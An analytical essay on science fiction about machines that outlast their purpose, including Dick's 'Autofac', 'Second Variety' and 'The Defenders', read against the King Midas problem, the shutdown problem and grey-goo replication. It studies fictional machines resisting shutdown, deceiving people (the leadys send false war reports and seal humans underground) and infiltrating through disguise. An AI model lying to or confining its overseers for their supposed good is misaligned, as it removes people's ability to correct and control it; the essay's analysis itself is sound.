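In the Greek legend, King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and it does, including his food. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the name "King Midas problem" for a machine that pursues an objective exactly as stated, even though the person left out other things they wanted, as Midas left out being able to eat.

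The trouble in Pohl's story is quantity. People wanted plenty, and the robots gave them food and clothes they could use, but kept increasing the supply after everyone had enough. Their wish arguably left out a stop condition, which would make this a version of Russell's problem too. But Midas has to beg a god to take back his gift, while the Board could give its robots a new order at any time.

Morey's drunken order that the robots use up his belongings is closer to what Russell has in mind. Henry wears a hole through the knee of a dress suit, which no normal person would do, and Morey has to stop him in case the inspectors notice.

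### Objections to the ending

Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, April 1954* (2018), a retrospective review, describes the story as not completely logical but credits Pohl with making it work. In Ansible's *Midas World*, a review of Pohl's 1983 collection of linked stories, the critic David Langford enjoys the "daft" premise but finds the resolution implausible even by the story's own rules. He asks "So what?" and, if robots can use up the goods, "Why now and not before?"

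Pohl's answer to the first question isn't very convincing. Therapists have conditioned people against waste, and humans have no reason to visit the robots' quarters, where they might get the idea. One official says that he and his colleagues were too close to the problem to see the solution. But the same officials have robots wearing out shoes almost as soon as they hear of Morey's scheme, and a country with more robot labor than it could use would probably have tried this years earlier.

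Langford's second question is harder to answer within the original story, since the factories go on making things that people don't need. *Midas World* follows some of the consequences. According to Kirkus Reviews, the robot plan has left out one poor consumer in "The Man Who Ate the World", first published in 1956. As a child he wanted a teddy bear, but his family was too busy meeting its quotas to give him one. As an adult he goes on consuming compulsively, so here a person, rather than a machine, carries on long after anyone requires it. In the stories Pohl added in the 1980s, Ansible reports, the satisfaction circuits make the robots more and more human, until the robots win the vote.

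The power that the officials dismissed as a small loss also proves important. By the time of "The Lord of the Skies" (1983), heat from fusion has ravaged the Earth, and most people live in orbit on energy that robots work at full capacity to send up from the ground. The hero's brother and ex-wife plan to destroy the stations that transmit it. The hero agrees to help them, then sends them on an interstellar flight so that the supply can continue.

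## The factory network that cannot be switched off: Dick's "Autofac"

The characters in Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" want to take production over from the machines but can't find a way, whereas the Ration Board in Pohl's "The Midas Plague" could have cut production whenever it liked. *Galaxy* published "Autofac" in November 1955, nineteen months after Pohl's story and under the same editor, Horace Gold. Fandom's *Autofac (short story)* reproduces the text.

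The automatic factories, or autofacs, date from the early days of a nuclear war, the Total Global Conflict, when an Institute of Applied Cybernetics controlled a worldwide network of them. Five years later the war is over, and nobody alive knows how to give the network an order. The autofacs still mine their own materials and send driverless trucks to the surviving settlements. Three men wait for one of these trucks near Kansas City. Perine and Morrison are local, and O'Neill, who comes from the Chicago area, is the closest they have to an expert on the system.

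### Getting the factory's attention

O'Neill records each attempt so that the men won't repeat themselves. He believes the factory could still interpret certain signals, perhaps half a dozen out of a billion. Goethe's apprentice has the same problem when he forgets the word that stops the broom, but O'Neill's odds are much worse. If there were six such signals and the men tried a different signal every minute, day and night, they would need about 270 years on average to find the first.

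They try to provoke the truck instead. When they smash the goods it has just unloaded, it radios the factory and drops an identical load. When they put the second load back on board, the truck tips it off again as fast as they can lift the cartons. The truck apparently treats a broken or returned load as an unfinished delivery.

In their third attempt, the settlers pretend that a tank of milk is bad by drinking from it, spitting it out and cursing. The truck ejects a form with boxes for defects such as sour, rancid or contaminated. This complaints procedure is the only way they can still communicate with the factory. O'Neill won't let Morrison tick any of the boxes, because the factory would test the milk, find nothing wrong and ignore them. In a space for further comments, Morrison writes that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled". The word is nonsense, so the factory has no test for it and has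 to send a representative to ask what it means.

The representative is an upright machine that speaks in the recorded voice of an Institute technician. It warns the settlers that it can't think conceptually and can only rearrange material it already has. O'Neill tries to move the discussion from milk to the larger question of closing the network. He explains that "pizzled" describes a product made when there is no need for it. The machine replies that the area does need milk, because its instructions list milk as essential to the human diet and there is no other supplier. O'Neill says they would rather go without until they can find cows, but there are no cows. Morrison says they will make synthetic milk themselves. The machine answers that the network will supply the settlers until they have another source, and Perine shouts that they can't find one while the network owns all the equipment.

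O'Neill finally drops the pretense and tells the machine that the war is over and nobody needs the network. The machine pauses at the door and replies that the "inoperative cycle" will not begin "until network production merely duplicates outside production". Its sampling shows no outside production, so the network will continue.

### A stop condition that nobody can reach

The network therefore has a stop condition, which it checks regularly and evaluates correctly. It will stop when people make for themselves what it makes for them, but to do that they need machinery and raw materials, and the network keeps both for as long as it runs.

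The rule doesn't contradict itself, though Morrison calls it a paradox. The state it describes could exist, and presumably did before the war, when people had their own factories and farms. But the rule provides no way to reach that state from zero.

Suppose a settlement drinks 1,000 gallons of milk a week, all of it from the network's equipment. Under the rule in the story, the network keeps the equipment until people are making 1,000 gallons without it, so their output stays at zero. If the network were also instructed to hand over a tenth of the equipment each week and deliver only the milk people couldn't yet make, they would produce 100 gallons in the first week, 200 in the second, and the full 1,000 by the tenth. Nobody would go short, and the network would then stop under its original rule.

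The lawn sprinkler with a sensor under the eaves also fails to reach its stop condition, but moving the sensor would solve the problem. The network's sensors work properly, and its own activity keeps the reading at zero. Better sensing, the designer Chris Noessel's remedy for Bradbury's house, would make no difference.

Wartime engineers might have made the network wait for a replacement supply because stopping too early would starve people, whereas stopping too late would only waste materials. The rule also prevents an enemy agent or a panicking official from talking a factory into closing. The engineers may not have expected the rule to matter much, since O'Neill says that the Institute had complete control over the network and could presumably have ended its work with an order. The war destroyed the knowledge needed to give that order, so satisfying the rule became the only way to stop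 the network.

The condition may also be less hopeless for some goods than for others. The settlers can't make milk without cows or equipment, but later in the story, after the trucks have stopped coming, they grow wheat, make coarse clothing and hammer out their own tools. They could have started this while the trucks were still running, but O'Neill's list never seems to include it. Wheat and rough cloth would hardly have duplicated the output of factories that deliver microscopes and radios. Still, the representative discusses milk as a separate case, which suggests that the network might give up production one product at a time.

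### Limits on the factories but not on the network

Perine asks nervously whether the Institute put any limit on the factories' growth. O'Neill explains that each factory has its own area but that the network as a whole is unbounded. Nothing limits how much a factory can take from its area, so if every area has a factory, together they can empty the planet. They have already used up half a dozen basic minerals.

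O'Neill's wife, Judith, says she feels that if she stamped hard enough she would fall into a factory tunnel. Her remark resembles the magazine's teaser for the story, quoted in Design World, about how Man can stand on his own two feet "when his own machines cut the ground out from under him".

The Institute also gave the network first claim on resources, ahead of people. This is reasonable while only the network can turn ore into medicine and tools. But the network takes metal that people who want to rebuild would need to replace it, so the rule makes the stop condition harder to reach every year.

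Force doesn't help either. O'Neill once short-circuited the fence around the Chicago factory long enough to steal some data tapes, and the factory put up a better fence. After the representative states its rule, Morrison hits it with a steel pipe and the others join in. A repair team rolls into the living room, crawls between the struggling people and carries off the wreckage, while an identical representative comes in through the door. O'Neill calls his friends idiots because attacking the network only teaches it to build more defenses.

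Still, no factory attacks a person in the story. The first representative doesn't resist the beating. The second tells the settlers that destroying equipment is against human interests, since raw materials are dangerously low and should go into consumer goods. Theorists of the shutdown problem worry about a machine that keeps people away from its off switch, but Dick's settlers have no switch for the network to guard.

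### The tungsten war

The second representative's remark about raw materials makes O'Neill wonder what the network is shortest of and what it would fight for. From a helicopter, he and Morrison watch an exploring crew from one factory cross a line of ore carts from another. The crew changes course slightly and keeps searching, because the factories normally condition their machines to ignore each other. To start a conflict, the men need two neighboring factories that have run out of the same material.

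The settlers work out the shortages from their back-order slips, which list goods people have ordered but not received. Detroit and Pittsburgh are both short of tungsten, so the settlers strip it from cutting tools, switches, magnets and surgical equipment and pile it up at a spot equally far from the two factories. Pittsburgh's machines arrive first and have almost cleared the heap when a machine from Detroit smashes into the leading cart. Both sides soon bring up guns, and the representatives join the fighting.

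The factories don't have to be stupid to start this fight, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the heap holds ten tons. If each factory takes half, each gets five tons. If one tries to take everything while the other holds back, the first gets all ten. If both try to take everything, each gets half but loses machinery worth three tons, for a net gain of two. Whatever Detroit does, Pittsburgh does better by trying to take everything, since it gets ten tons instead of five or two instead of none. The same is true for Detroit, so each ends up with two tons when it could have had five. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

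Fighting makes sense for a factory only while it loses less material than the five tons it can win. Beyond that, it does better to give up the heap. The war in the story goes on until it has wrecked the factories, so it passes this point early. Neither side has a rule for abandoning a find. The network's makers gave its production a stop condition that nobody can meet, and they seem to have given its search for materials none.

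When O'Neill gets back to the settlement, Judith hands him a notice from the Kansas City factory suspending all shipments. Earlier, the network would not stop delivering milk because the settlers had no other supply. They still have none, but now it stops delivering everything. It needed tungsten to make consumer goods, and the struggle for tungsten has taken precedence over making them. O'Neill has found something the network ranks above its customers, and so has halted deliveries without meeting the stop condition.

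### Thirteen months later

The factories find allies, and the war lasts for more than a year. By then, Dick writes, the settlements have "fallen into semibarbarism". The houses are shabby, and most of the remaining goods are broken. People travel between settlements in horse-drawn carts, although they have converted a few trucks to burn wood, and they communicate by telegraph. They are still organized enough to produce food and clothing and exchange them regularly.

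O'Neill, Judith and Perine watch the end of the Kansas City factory from a pile of broken concrete. A damaged cart creeps back with a few scraps of metal while a flying bomb from San Francisco circles overhead. The scraps act as bait, as the tungsten did on a larger scale. The factory needs them and opens its entrance, and the bomb follows the cart inside.

O'Neill announces that they have destroyed the network, then asks whether that was what they wanted. Rocha and Cunha Junior, in *Natureza Programada* ("Programmed Nature"), take his hesitation as a sign that people may no longer know how to live without the factories. This fits the state of the settlements, but O'Neill also has a practical reason for regret. During the helicopter trip, he and Morrison flew over a colony of starving people trying to rebuild a ruined town by hand, and O'Neill said it wouldn't work because people needed machines.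 He wanted to take over the factories, but his plan destroyed them along with whatever was controlling them. Unlike Forster's characters in "The Machine Stops", who die when their Machine breaks down, Dick's survive, but the equipment they hoped to inherit is now mostly slag.

O'Neill and Morrison go down through the wreckage to look for anything they can use. They feel a vibration under the lowest level and cut through the floor into a sealed chamber, where an assembly line is running at full speed. The machines stop, weld the hole shut and start again. On the surface, the men find a nozzle that fires a small metal pellet into the sky every few moments, changing its angle each time. One pellet has hit the rock face and split open. It contains machines smaller than ants, which are building a tiny rectangle of steel. Another pellet landed earlier, and its machines have nearly finished a miniature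 copy of the factory.

Readers have disagreed about this ending. *The customer’s always right* (2018), a review in the student newspaper The Tech, describes every factory launching rockets to the stars in search of resources for a dead race. In the story, however, people are still alive, and space travel is only O'Neill's guess that some of the pellets might go fast enough to leave Earth. In *I’m Sterile—but My Robot’s Not*, a Stanford student essay, Srinivasan (2001) finds some hope in the scene. The story has no children, perhaps because radiation has made people sterile, and the factories may carry something of humanity to other worlds.

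O'Neill says only that they are back where they started, and that he doesn't know whether this is for better or worse. His situation has changed a little, though, because the new factories are tiny and the settlers now have fields and workshops. If the seeds carry the old stop condition, the new factories will take samples and detect some outside production for the first time. But Dick doesn't say whether they carry it, and the settlers still can't make milk.

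### Whether anyone needs the goods

Summaries of "Autofac" often wrongly describe it as a story about overproduction. Philip K. Dick Fans, a reference site, prints one by the critic Hazel Pierce, in which survivors struggle to set up a farming economy and "the glut of manufactured stuff proves burden, not boon". The Tech calls the products virtually useless. On this reading, "Autofac" would be much the same story as "The Midas Plague", set after a war.

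The text gives little support for Pierce's reading. Most of each shipment is food, and the rest includes medical supplies, clothing and tools. The factories work from the settlements' orders as well as their own analysis of what people need. The back-order slips are the clearest evidence, because they show demand the factories haven't met. The men destroy the first load to provoke the truck, and O'Neill's definition of "pizzled" is part of a trick. When the deliveries stop, the settlements fall apart. Pierce also puts the farming too early, since the settlers turn to it only after the goods have gone.

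The network's wartime mandate has lapsed. The Institute gave the factories control of industry because of the war, and the settlers want it back now that the war has ended. They need milk, but they object to having a single supplier that they can't instruct or replace. A second summary on Philip K. Dick Fans, by Steven Owen Godersky, more accurately calls the arrangement "a kind of utopia" in which people want control of their own means of production. The network is also harder to dismiss than a machine that cooks for the dead, because the representative is right that people would suffer if it stopped, as the following year shows.

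Rocha and Cunha Junior describe the factories' production as excessive and indifferent to human needs. Calling it excessive is fair if that refers to how fast the network uses up minerals. Calling it indifferent is doubtful, because the network records what people need in some detail, although it has no way to record that they would like to meet those needs themselves.

### Too stupid and too clever

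In *Autofac (short story, streaming episode)*, from Robotics Through Science Fiction, the roboticist Robin Murphy argues that Dick combines two contradictory technologies. One is a factory so stupid that it keeps producing after a war has reduced the population and the demand for goods, which Murphy finds plausible. The other is a factory smart enough to adapt its whole manufacturing process to survive physical and electronic attacks. Murphy finds this less plausible, and not plausible at all in a factory that can't detect its own overproduction.

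The objection depends partly on the common summary, but there is no surplus for the network to notice. Its rule requires it to check for outside production, and it correctly finds none.

Even if the factories were making too much, the orthogonality thesis would answer part of Murphy's complaint. It separates capability from goals, so a very capable network could recognize that nobody wants its goods and still keep making them. But the thesis doesn't explain why such a network would fail to notice a surplus, because noticing things is part of being capable.

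The objection is stronger if it leaves out overproduction and compares the network's skills with each other. Toward the end of the war, the factories develop bombs that Judith considers better than anything people had. Yet a made-up word defeats their complaints system, and neither the Detroit nor the Pittsburgh factory seems to recognize anything odd about a heap of surgical instruments and magnets appearing exactly halfway between them. The orthogonality thesis doesn't answer this version of the objection, because these are all questions of skill.

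One possible explanation is that the factory doesn't share the limits of its representative, which describes itself as a data-collecting machine. A system trained or equipped only for engineering could also be excellent at it and poor at recognizing a trick. The Institute might even have installed the plans for the seeds in advance, since O'Neill guesses that someone set the sealed chamber to continue after the rest of the factory had gone. But Dick doesn't explain how the factories learned to design weapons, so Murphy's doubt is justified on that point.

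Murphy compares the story with a real plant, General Motors' Saginaw Vanguard. By Murphy's account, it opened in 1982, relied mainly on robots and won awards for its performance. It closed in 1992 because it was making parts for cars that people weren't buying. The comparison fits Norbert Wiener's bottle factory better than "Autofac", because General Motors had a glut and managers who could close the plant once they recognized it, while Dick's settlers have a shortage and no managers to shut the factories down.

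### Dick's intentions and von Neumann's automata

The writer Thomas Disch included "Autofac" in his 1971 anthology *The Ruins of Earth* and described it as one of science fiction's earliest ecological warnings. Dick commented on this in a 1976 note, which Philip K. Dick Fans reprints, saying he had imagined that fully automated factories might begin to show "the instinct for survival which organic living entities have" and might arrive at similar solutions.

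The text supports both readings. Disch could point to the exhausted minerals and the tunnels. Dick's imagery favors his own account, since the search machines signal to one another like bees, the dying factory splits like a dried pod, and the story's last words are about its "metal seeds".

An instinct for survival is different from the self-preservation that follows from instrumental convergence, in which a machine stays on because it can't finish its task otherwise. One way to tell them apart would be to let the settlers produce everything they needed. A network that survived only to supply people would then go into its inoperative cycle, while one with an instinct would find a reason to carry on. No one in the story meets this condition, so the question stays open. The representative tells the settlers exactly what would shut the network down, which suggests that it stays on only to supply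 them. The sealed chamber looks more like evidence of an instinct, though a network that expects to supply people indefinitely would also have reason to build one.

Dick's factories resemble the self-replicating machine that John von Neumann had described a few years earlier, and writers have wondered whether Dick knew about it. History of Information's *One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication* (2013) says the story was "possibly influenced" by von Neumann's theory but gives no evidence. Srinivasan notes that Dick certainly knew of von Neumann's game theory, citing the critic Patricia Warrick, and reasons that he could have read the papers on automata too.

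Dick could have read von Neumann's *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, which appeared in print three years before his literary agency received the manuscript of "Autofac" on October 11, 1954. There is also good evidence that he knew about game theory. His first published novel, *Solar Lottery* (1955), contains what EBSCO calls a "mini-dissertation" on the subject, and he had finished a version of the novel by March 1954. Srinivasan sees game theory in the tungsten plot of "Autofac" and an allusion to Wiener in the name of the Institute of Applied Cybernetics.

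None of this shows that Dick had read about self-replication in particular. The distinctive part of von Neumann's design is a description that the machine both follows and copies, and nothing in "Autofac" corresponds to it. The pellets contain small machines that build a factory, but Dick doesn't say what guides their building or whether they carry a plan for the next generation of seeds. He could have taken the idea of a factory that grows from seeds from an ordinary plant, and his 1976 note mentions living things but no mathematician.

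The story also damaged Dick's relationship with *Galaxy*. Gold often altered the stories he accepted, and his changes to "Autofac" annoyed Dick. According to Philip K. Dick Fans, Dick told Gold he would sell him nothing more unless the alterations stopped, even though the magazine was his main source of income. *Galaxy* didn't publish him again until "War Game" in 1959.

### The television version

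The anthology series *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams* adapted the story in an episode written by Travis Beacham, directed by Peter Horton and set twenty years after the war. Den of Geek's *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams episode 8 review* describes a factory that pollutes the land and turns out clothes, electronics and Christmas decorations that nobody wants. The episode does show the overproduction that readers have found in Dick's story. The settlers complain that a pair of sneakers is pizzled, whereas in the story it is the milk.

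The factory sends Alice, an android who looks like a woman and has a far more complex mind than the representative in Dick's story. The settlers' engineer, Emily Zabriskie, threatens to switch her off, and Alice helps the group bring a bomb into the factory. The factory's robots kill Morrison and Perine before they can use it. Inside, Emily finds bodies in capsules, including a copy of herself. Alice explains that the war killed everyone. The factory had no reason to exist without customers, so it built some and made them believe they were human survivors. When faults appear in their programming, it reprograms the whole community.

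This changes the problem more than the new characters do. Dick's network continues because living people still need supplies. The television factory has lost its purpose completely and restores it by manufacturing customers. The Ration Board in "The Midas Plague" similarly adjusts robots to want surplus hats, but human officials make that decision, whereas the television factory acts alone and its customers don't know. Apple TV's synopsis of the episode, *Autofac* (2018), says that the rebels may be "the perfect consumers after all". However, they don't want the goods, which seems odd given that the factory could design its own customers.

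Emily has already discovered what she is and planted a virus in her own code. When the factory tries to alter her programming, the virus spreads to it and shuts it down, and she goes home to her boyfriend. The factory modeled her on the woman who invented it, so the episode's characters have something close to the knowledge that Dick's settlers lost with the Institute. Den of Geek considers this ending happier than Dick's, and his more cynical about whether people can avoid industrial production.

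The Tech reads the original as an allegory of inevitable resource wars in a consumer culture, and the adaptation as a story about agency. "Inevitable" is too strong, because the original's factory machines were passing each other peacefully until the settlers set a trap for them, although O'Neill does wonder what would have happened as materials grew scarcer. Agency matters in both versions. In the adaptation, Emily wants her people to live without the factory and gets her wish. O'Neill, in the original, wants to run the factories himself, but the story ends with the nozzle behind him still firing out the seeds of new ones that he can't control either.

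## Weapons and factories that outlast their war

The factories in "Autofac" learn from each attack how to build better defenses, which an army would want in wartime, when the attackers are the enemy. Three earlier stories by Philip K. Dick and a later one by Frederik Pohl also follow wartime machinery after the war has ended or lost its point. Such machinery has to keep working when people shoot at it or cut off its supplies. Anyone who tries to stop it afterwards may have to use the same methods, and it will resist them too unless its builders gave it a way to tell owners from enemies.

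### A gun with a repair service

The simplest of these machines appears in Dick's *The Gun*, which *Planet Stories* printed in September 1952. Explorers from another solar system have seen the glow of an atomic explosion and come to look at the planet where it happened. They find fused slag, poisoned air and no sign of life. The captain is about to head home when two well-aimed shells cripple the ship and force it to land.

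Three of the crew walk to a ruined city to see who fired and find a huge gun turning on its base with nobody operating it. Dorle, the navigator, tosses a rock into the air, and the barrel swings to follow it, though it has not reacted to the people standing nearby. He concludes that the gun fires at anything above the ground and will keep firing until it wears out.

The gun stands above a vault of books, films and art. Its purpose has only partly lapsed, because the collection is still worth protecting. The gun can't detect that the enemy has gone. It treats anything in the air as hostile, which may have worked well enough while bombers were attacking the city. Now it shoots at the only people who would look after the collection. The story mentions no signal that a friendly craft could use to identify itself, so the gun might have shot at the owners too if they had come back by air.

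The designers expected attacks from above and left the gun defenseless against people on foot. The crew smash it with crowbars and hammers, carry off the warheads and finish repairing their ship. They leave for home, planning to return for the treasure now that the gun can't fire on them. A half-broken detector picks up the roar of the ship, and the base of the gun strains to turn. A hundred miles away, carts loaded with cables, gunsights, tools and atomic warheads come out of the ground. The story ends with the carts on their way to the city.

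The gun has no stop condition, and because of the carts it may not even wear out. The crew destroyed the part they could see, but the weapon also includes a depot they know nothing about. They had little chance of discovering it, because the carts stayed underground for the five days the gun lay in pieces and set out only when there was a target the gun couldn't follow.

### The factory that wins a siege

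Pohl's "The Waging of the Peace" is about factories with even stronger defenses. It was first printed in the August 1959 issue of *Galaxy*, according to its bibliography page on Author Wars. It is the sequel to "The Wizards of Pung's Corners", in which the US Army attacks a small town that refuses to let advertising agencies in. The soldiers' weapons are too complicated for anyone to use, and the townspeople win and make their mayor, Jack Tighe, president.

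Tighe forbids all advertising and sales techniques. Ordinary companies would make less if they sold less, but after the nuclear war the country's goods come from automatic factories deep underground, which are almost invulnerable and keep sending out new products. Unlike the Ration Board in "The Midas Plague", Tighe's government wants to cut production and can't.

Bill Cossett, a car dealer, asks Tighe to relax the rules but is instead drafted into the force besieging a factory. The soldiers can't destroy the factory, so they attack the trucks that come out of it. The trucks have strong defenses, ammunition is scarce, and the factory adapts to the attacks, so it gets harder to beat.

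In this siege the besiegers run short first, whereas in an ordinary siege the people inside usually do. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the factory sends out ten trucks a day, each truck takes five shells to destroy, and the army makes 40 shells a day. The army uses ten more shells a day than it makes, so a reserve of 1,000 lasts 100 days. If the factory improves its trucks until each takes eight shells, the daily shortfall rises to 40 and the same reserve lasts only 25 days.

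Tighe's secretary suggests that people enter the factory disguised as raw materials. Absurd as it sounds, the plan exploits a real gap in the defenses, because the factory has to let materials in to keep working. Cossett and his colleagues eventually get in and cut off its supply. A shortage of parts would have stopped even John von Neumann's self-replicating machine.

The besiegers are celebrating with a picnic near the factory exit when another truck comes out. They destroy it, and shiny objects float out of the broken crates. The factory has adapted to the shortage of materials, as it did to the shelling, and now makes its products from pure force fields. It no longer needs resources that people could use, so it may stop taking them, but people have also lost the only limit on its output that they had managed to exploit. Making force fields would presumably still take energy, which the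 besiegers could try to cut off next, though they have reason to expect the factory to adapt to that too. They will also have no way to get rid of the new products when they become old models.

### How the claws came to look like people

Pohl's factory changes its methods but keeps making consumer goods, whereas the arms factories in *Second Variety* (Dick, 1953) redesign their own weapons. The Soviet Union has almost won a nuclear war when the other side, whose governments have moved to the moon, introduces the "claws". These small metal spheres have spinning blades and find people by their warmth. Automatic factories build them deep underground behind the Soviet lines. Technicians on the moon improve the early designs, but the factories later take over the design work, and people stay away because the factories are too dangerous to approach.

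A claw doesn't distinguish between Russians and Americans. United Nations troops, whose side built the claws, wear a wrist tab that emits radiation to disable any claw that comes close, and a soldier who loses his tab is attacked like anyone else. The tab switches the claw off without marking its wearer as an ally, so for a machine built to reach warm bodies it is an obstacle, like the lid of a bunker.

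Major Hendricks, an American officer, walks to the Soviet lines for talks. On the way, a thin, silent boy called David starts following him, carrying a teddy bear. Near the Soviet bunker, two soldiers called Rudi and Klaus shoot the boy, and wheels and relays spill out of him. The soldiers and a young woman called Tasso tell Hendricks that the factories have begun making machines that look human. Variety One is a wounded soldier who begs to come in, and David is Variety Three. Once one of these machines is inside a bunker, it lets in the rest. The new types have a lead lining, so the tabs don't work on them. Nobody has identified the second variety.

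Dick doesn't describe how the factories arrive at these designs, though Klaus says each kind got closer to people than the last. Selection could explain much of this if the factories varied their designs, found out which machines got into bunkers, and built more of those.

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 claws, of which 990 are plain spheres and ten happen to look a little like a crouching person. One sphere in 100 gets into a bunker, compared with one lookalike in ten. If the factory divides each new batch of 1,000 between the two shapes in proportion to how many of each got in last time, the number of lookalikes rises from 10 to 92, then 503, then 910, without any intent to deceive.

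Lead linings could spread in the same way, because a lined claw can attack people on both sides. A lining makes little difference while most of the people within reach are Soviet soldiers. As the Soviet bunkers fall, a larger share of the people left are wearing tabs, which protect them from unlined claws. The closer the claws came to winning the war, the greater the advantage they would gain from being able to attack their owners.

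Selection alone probably couldn't have produced David so quickly. The claws have been in use for less than a year, yet David can give his full name and say his parents died in the blast six years earlier. The factories must have some understanding of how soldiers behave, including that they will take in a child. But they could use that understanding to meet the same test, which is whether the machine gets in.

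The Americans have some warning, because Hendricks has noticed new types of claw, but he takes them as a sign that the new designs are more efficient. The war seems to be going well, and no one goes to the factories to look. Keeping people away from the machinery protects them from accidents, but it also prevents them from learning about a new weapon before they encounter it.

### When a product becomes an enemy

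Rudi insists that the claws are only "machines with a job", while Hendricks wonders whether they are a new species that will replace humanity. The early spheres fit Rudi's description, since they attack whatever is warm. David is more complicated, because he walks with Hendricks for hours without hurting him, apparently so that Hendricks will lead him to a bunker. But a simple rule to follow a person until a door opens would produce the same behavior, and David's conversation, mostly one-line answers and silences, doesn't suggest much more than that.

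Suspicion divides the group. Klaus kills Rudi, claiming that he is the second variety, but Rudi's remains are flesh and bone. The others set out for Hendricks's own bunker, where a voice on the radio claims to be one of his officers and keeps telling him to come down. The bunker is full of Davids. Tasso rescues Hendricks with a powerful bomb and later shoots Klaus, who bursts into gears and wheels.

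Tasso looks after the injured Hendricks overnight and asks how to get to the Moon Base. He leads her to a hidden escape ship, which has one seat and a lock that responds only to his eye. She takes the seat by force and promises to send help if he tells her how to find the base. He gives her the signal code, and she leaves. Then he reads the plate on Klaus's remains, which identifies Klaus as the fourth variety, but a line of identical Tassos is already coming toward him over the ash.

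In Tasso, the factories have produced an enemy with intentions. She could have killed Hendricks at any time, but she keeps him alive because he can help her reach many more people in a place she can't find alone. Her plan depends on what he knows and what he will believe, and a fixed rule like David's wouldn't produce it. She may still have the same goal as the first claws. She shows no hatred, admires the ship, and tells Hendricks that people build fine things. This reading fits the orthogonality thesis, since the factories could have made their weapons far more intelligent without changing their purpose.

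The original goal doesn't explain the bomb so easily. Hendricks realizes that a factory designed it to destroy the other varieties, which aren't alive and aren't the enemy in the war. Tasso has told him that each variety comes from a different factory and that they don't seem to work together, so they may be competing, as the factories in "Autofac" do over tungsten. Or the bomb may help a Tasso win a soldier's trust, as it did with him. Hendricks believes the machines have started to arm against each other, which would be an aim that nobody gave them. The thought cheers him a little as the Tassos reach for him.

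### Robots that stop the war

*Galaxy* published Dick's *The Defenders* four months before "Second Variety" appeared. In the story, robots called leadys are given a war to fight and stop it. Americans and Soviets have lived deep underground for eight years, making weapons for the leadys to use on a surface they believe is radioactive. Security officers find the first evidence that the fighting has stopped when they notice that a leady just back from the battlefield isn't radioactive.

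Three men go up to investigate, and soldiers follow. The leadys warn them that the surface is deadly and try to escort them back down. The soldiers open fire, but the leadys don't shoot back because their builders made them unable to harm people. At dawn, the men hear a rooster and see a green valley with farmhouses and a windmill.

The war ended as soon as the people went underground. A leady explains that the robots analyzed the war's purpose before continuing it and found none, except perhaps in terms of human needs. They concluded that people had to use up their hatred before they could live together. Ever since, they have destroyed the weapons that arrive from below and sent back false news of the fighting, including photographs of a tabletop model of a ruined San Francisco. They have repaired the real city and look after the streets, gardens and water mains until the owners return.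 Bradbury's house also works for absent owners, but the leadys know where their owners are and have chosen to keep them away.

In this story, people rather than machines carry on producing after the purpose has gone. They eat synthetic food and work in factories to supply a war that stopped eight years ago. They would presumably stop if they won, but they rely on the leadys for news of the war, and the leadys deceive them. Norbert Wiener's bottle manufacturer was just as badly informed, though not because anyone was deceiving him.

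The leadys stop because they judge the war by what it does for people, not simply because they are clever. Tasso is clever too, and a machine with her goal could agree that the war was useless to humanity and still go on killing.

The leadys' restraint doesn't stop them from lying to people or shutting them in. Franks, the security commander, immediately wants to go below, organize a force and defeat the Soviets while they are still fooled. The leadys had predicted that people would want to continue the war, and have already melted the tunnel shut with bombs kept in place for such an emergency. The lead and rock meant to protect the people underground now help imprison them, including the wife of one of the three men.

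People can't overrule the leadys any more than they can overrule Pohl's factory. This is a form of the shutdown problem, because the leadys won't let people take back control of the war even if the robots' theory of history is wrong. They believe that each war has been a step toward a united world and that this one will be the last, which is speculative. The story gives some early evidence for the theory. Before Franks gives up the idea of fighting, most of his soldiers have taken off their helmets and wandered outside to look at the valley.

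## Grey goo: the idea, the arithmetic and the retreat

The machines in Pohl's and Dick's stories make or guard something besides themselves, such as milk, hats or a vault of books. Even the seeds in "Autofac" grow into factories that presumably have goods to deliver. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described a machine that might make only copies of itself. He meant it as a warning about real technology.

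Drexler wrote about the molecular assembler, a proposed device that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bond where its designer wants. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, summarizes the book's hopes that assemblers would build anything with absolute precision and no pollution, and that people would settle the solar system and come close to immortality.

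A single assembler would be too slow to be useful. At a million atoms a second, the speed in Drexler's example, it would take 1.6 billion years to make a gram of diamond, which contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. The solution is for assemblers to build more assemblers first, until there are enough of them to make something useful.

The danger is that some replicators might never get to useful work. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) quotes Drexler's warning that artificial "plants" no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real ones with leaves that nothing can eat, and that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People in the field called this the problem of *grey goo*, a hypothetical mass of microscopic replicators that turn their surroundings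 into copies of themselves. Drexler explained that the replicators need not be grey or gooey, and that the name was a reminder that they could outcompete living things and still be less inspiring than crabgrass.

Grey goo has no lapsed purpose, because nobody wanted it. It stops only when it runs out of material, as John von Neumann's self-replicating machine does in its reservoir of parts. Drexler thought the replicators could be too tough, too small and too quick to spread for people to stop, at least if nobody had prepared.

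### Thirty-six doublings

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, reprints Drexler's example of how fast replicators could multiply. A replicator made of a billion atoms floats in a bottle of chemicals. Assembling a million atoms a second, it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as fast as a bacterium. Working alone, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. But each copy also makes copies, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in the same ten hours.

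If all the atoms are carbon, each of those 69 billion replicators weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and together they weigh less than a grain of rice. After about 28 more hours of doubling, they would weigh as much as the Earth.

| Doublings | Time | Combined mass |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 10 hours | 1.4 milligrams |
| 66 | 18 hours | 1.5 tonnes |
| 108 | 30 hours | More than all living things |
| 138 | 38 hours | More than the Earth |

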